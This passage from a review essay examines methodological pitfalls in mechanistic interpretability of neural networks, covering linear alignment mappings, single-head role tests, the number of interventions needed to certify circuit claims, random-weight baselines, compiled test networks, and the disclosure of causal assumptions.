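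One reason to allow rotations and little else is that the next layer multiplies a state by a matrix, so a linear mapping finds quantities in a form that the network could use in one step. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear mapping came close to a perfect score only once training had finished, while the most complicated mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. But Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and they see no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Choosing a formula beforehand can help. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix fixed which state stood for which number before they patched it into a model, so the patching could not adjust the mapping to produce the right answers.

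Even linear mappings can mislead, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023. Suppose neuron A is 1 when a name is repeated and −1 when it isn't, but no later layer uses this value. Neuron B does affect the output but is always 0 in normal use. A search for a direction that controls the output may find the one halfway between A and B. Copying the value along this direction from a run with A = 1 into a run with A = −1 changes A to 0 and B to 1. The output changes, although the network normally uses neither neuron to handle repeated names. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of distributed alignment search replied that such a direction still lets researchers predict and control the network. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than that the network itself uses the direction.

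### Judging one head at a time

In 2023 Kaiyue Wen, Yuchen Li, Bingbin Liu and Andrej Risteski studied transformers trained to match brackets. The textbook algorithm keeps a list called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes the latest one when a closing bracket arrives. A researcher might therefore look for a head that attends to the latest unmatched bracket. Wen and colleagues proved that one layer's attention can be almost random while the whole network still does the task. In their experiments, ordinary training produced very different solutions. An attention pattern, whether stack-like or unstructured, is therefore weak evidence about whether a network keeps a stack.

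In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) used four tests to examine claims about the roles of individual heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

1. Removing the head harms one kind of task more than others.
2. A simple classifier can read the task from the head's activity.
3. Restoring the head's original activity repairs the harm.
4. Copying the activity into a prompt that asks for another operation makes the model carry out the copied operation.

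Researchers often assign a role to a head based on the first three tests. None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four.

In Qwen2.5-7B, one head looked promising on sums with clock times. Removing a group of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answers by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. In a control, however, copying activity from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying something about the source prompt in general rather than a specific instruction to add.

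Quirke cautions that the failures may mean either that no single head holds the operation or that the test can't move it. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full transfer test. A related method could insert a known task into a prompt that did not specify one, raising the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent, but it could not override an explicit instruction to do something else. Overriding did work in a small network trained to add and subtract, though in only one of three training runs.

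A head can also do more than the task that led researchers to it. Head L23H12 in Qwen stood out most in the search for arithmetic heads, but when Quirke widened the range of tasks, removing it also damaged exact answers outside arithmetic. The head matters mainly while the model is producing the answer, and it seems to help the model output particular answers, whatever calculation produced them. Calling it an "arithmetic head" would have reflected the choice of prompts more than what the head does.

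### How many interventions a claim needs

Nobody can try every pair of prompts, even with full access to a model. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculated how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Among all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, they look for the one that is hardest to tell from the real one. The information distance D* is the average amount of information that each trial provides for telling those two apart, when the experimenter chooses the most useful trials available. If α is the acceptable probability of asserting a false claim, the expected number of trials is at least

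log(1/α)/D*

If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues give an exact example with two small networks, one containing loops and the other a simple chain, that produce identical outputs after two steps for every input. If experiments record only the input and that output, D* is zero for any claim that is true of one network and false of the other. Recording a single internal unit favours the true description by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Similarly, counting only comparisons cannot distinguish selection sort from bubble sort.

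Most of the claims that He and colleagues tested say that a small set of attention heads carries a piece of information. To check one, they copy the heads' outputs from one prompt to another and see whether the model gives the answer that belongs to the source prompt. The claim might be that this works more than 90 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 95 per cent, D* is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167

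With α = 0.05, the minimum is then about 180 interventions. If the true rate is only 91 per cent, the minimum is about 5,200. When the true rate is near the threshold, the minimum is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between them, so a claim that is barely true takes a very large number of interventions to establish.

Researchers usually estimate the success rate on a fixed batch of prompts and report whether it passes. He and colleagues simulated this practice with claims that were false by half a percentage point. The claims passed 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000.

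They then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they registered a claim that at most a certain number of heads was enough, and a range for the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. For 89 per cent of the certified claims, the number fell within the registered range. A search and a pilot study had already picked out sets of heads that looked sufficient, so this success rate does not mean that 220 of 223 published explanations are right. The audits show that researchers can predict how many interventions such a claim will need and then establish it with a known risk of error.

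Equally accurate networks can have circuits of different sizes. Three models of the same family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads to carry the answer, while a smaller and a larger one needed three. Thirty small recurrent networks, all perfectly accurate on another task, each needed two, three or four hidden units. Some of these differences depend on the success rate chosen as the threshold. If the best pair of heads succeeds 89 per cent of the time in one network and 91 per cent in another, a 90 per cent threshold gives them different circuit sizes, although the two networks may work in almost the same way.

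The certified claims are about which components carry a variable, not which textbook algorithm computes it. He and colleagues copied the heads' outputs at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. A set of heads could therefore pass by carrying an answer that earlier layers had computed with any algorithm. Quirke's controls are designed to detect this by checking whether copied activity transfers an operation or only an answer. To certify an algorithm, an experimenter would also have to test its intermediate variables, and the nearest false mechanism would be a rival algorithm that handles them almost identically.

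### Random weights and known algorithms

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should guard against similar false discoveries by applying each method to networks with random weights as well. If B random networks have the same design, and r of them score at least as high as the trained one, the probability of such a score by chance is estimated as

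p = (r + 1)/(B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p below 0.05, provided that none of them matches the trained network.

The paper applies this test to classifiers that read information from the internal states of BERT. In judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, classifiers on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. In identifying parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only classifiers on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves, but the comparison removes the reason to credit it to training.

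A researcher could apply the same check to a fitted curve by repeating Balogh's capacity test on every head of a GPT-2 small with random weights and fitting the Bloom filter formula to each. If many of them reached an R² near 1, the value for L1H11 would be weak evidence of what that head had learned. But a better fit than random networks produce would show only that the architecture and the method don't produce the result without training. A network that had learned the Pizza algorithm would probably fit the Clock formula better than random networks do, even though the Clock is the wrong explanation for it.

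Researchers can also test a method on networks whose algorithms they already know. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then score any method on how often it finds the compiled program and how often it reports one that isn't there. To test curve fitting this way, someone could compile a Bloom filter and several rival mechanisms, measure their error curves, and count how often the best fit identifies the right mechanism.

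Compiled weights differ from trained ones, so a method may succeed on them and fail on real models. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to get closer to real models by performing interchange interventions during training and adjusting the weights until the outputs change as a chosen algorithm requires. InterpBench, a collection of test networks from 2024, uses a stricter version that also trains the rest of the network to have no influence on the answer, a constraint that ordinary training doesn't impose.

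A trained network can differ greatly from a hand-written algorithm for the same task. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to track brackets. The hand-written algorithm used three attention heads and 15 neurons, while the trained network used all eight heads and all 256 neurons in each layer. McCann argues that a compiled reference contains whatever its author wrote, which may not be what a trained model does. McCann therefore built a reference from the trained network's own weights.

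That choice meant that three of McCann's four tests could not fail. McCann had set pass marks before the analysis for behaviour, weights, the effects of patching and the effects of ablation. The weights matched because the reference was the network itself, and the method of prediction mathematically guaranteed that the predicted effects of patching and ablation would match too. Only the test of behaviour could have failed, and it did, missing its mark by a factor of 1.74. When McCann used the reference to predict effects in separately trained networks, the correlation with the measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the mark of 0.99. McCann reports all of this openly. Roberts and Pashler ask which results a theory with a good fit could not have fitted, and it is just as useful to ask which results would have missed a pass mark.

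### Stating the assumptions

All these interventions depend on assumptions. In the Mary and John study, Wang and colleagues inferred a circuit from the effects of patching. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind this inference: that the circuit includes every route the model uses to find the name, that patching does not activate a route that is normally idle, and that the difference between the scores for the two names measures the behaviour of interest. A high score for the circuit shows that the intervention changed something, but it doesn't test any of these assumptions or show why the change identifies this mechanism.

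Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five treated a score, such as how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the claim, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

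The audit is small, and one person coded papers that Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately. Their extension to 30 papers with two coders adds very little. It again found no section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would rarely appear. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

Lin and Liu propose that authors do five things:

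1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

They recognise that authors could fill such a section with standard phrases, and they want reviewers to check whether the assumptions could really fail.

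Joshi and colleagues propose matching each claim to the kind of evidence behind it, and illustrate this with models that refuse harmful requests. If a layer's activity predicts refusal, a researcher may claim that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the activity makes the model refuse, the researcher may claim that the change causes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer contains the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of attack. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt needs stronger evidence than a success rate averaged over many prompts.
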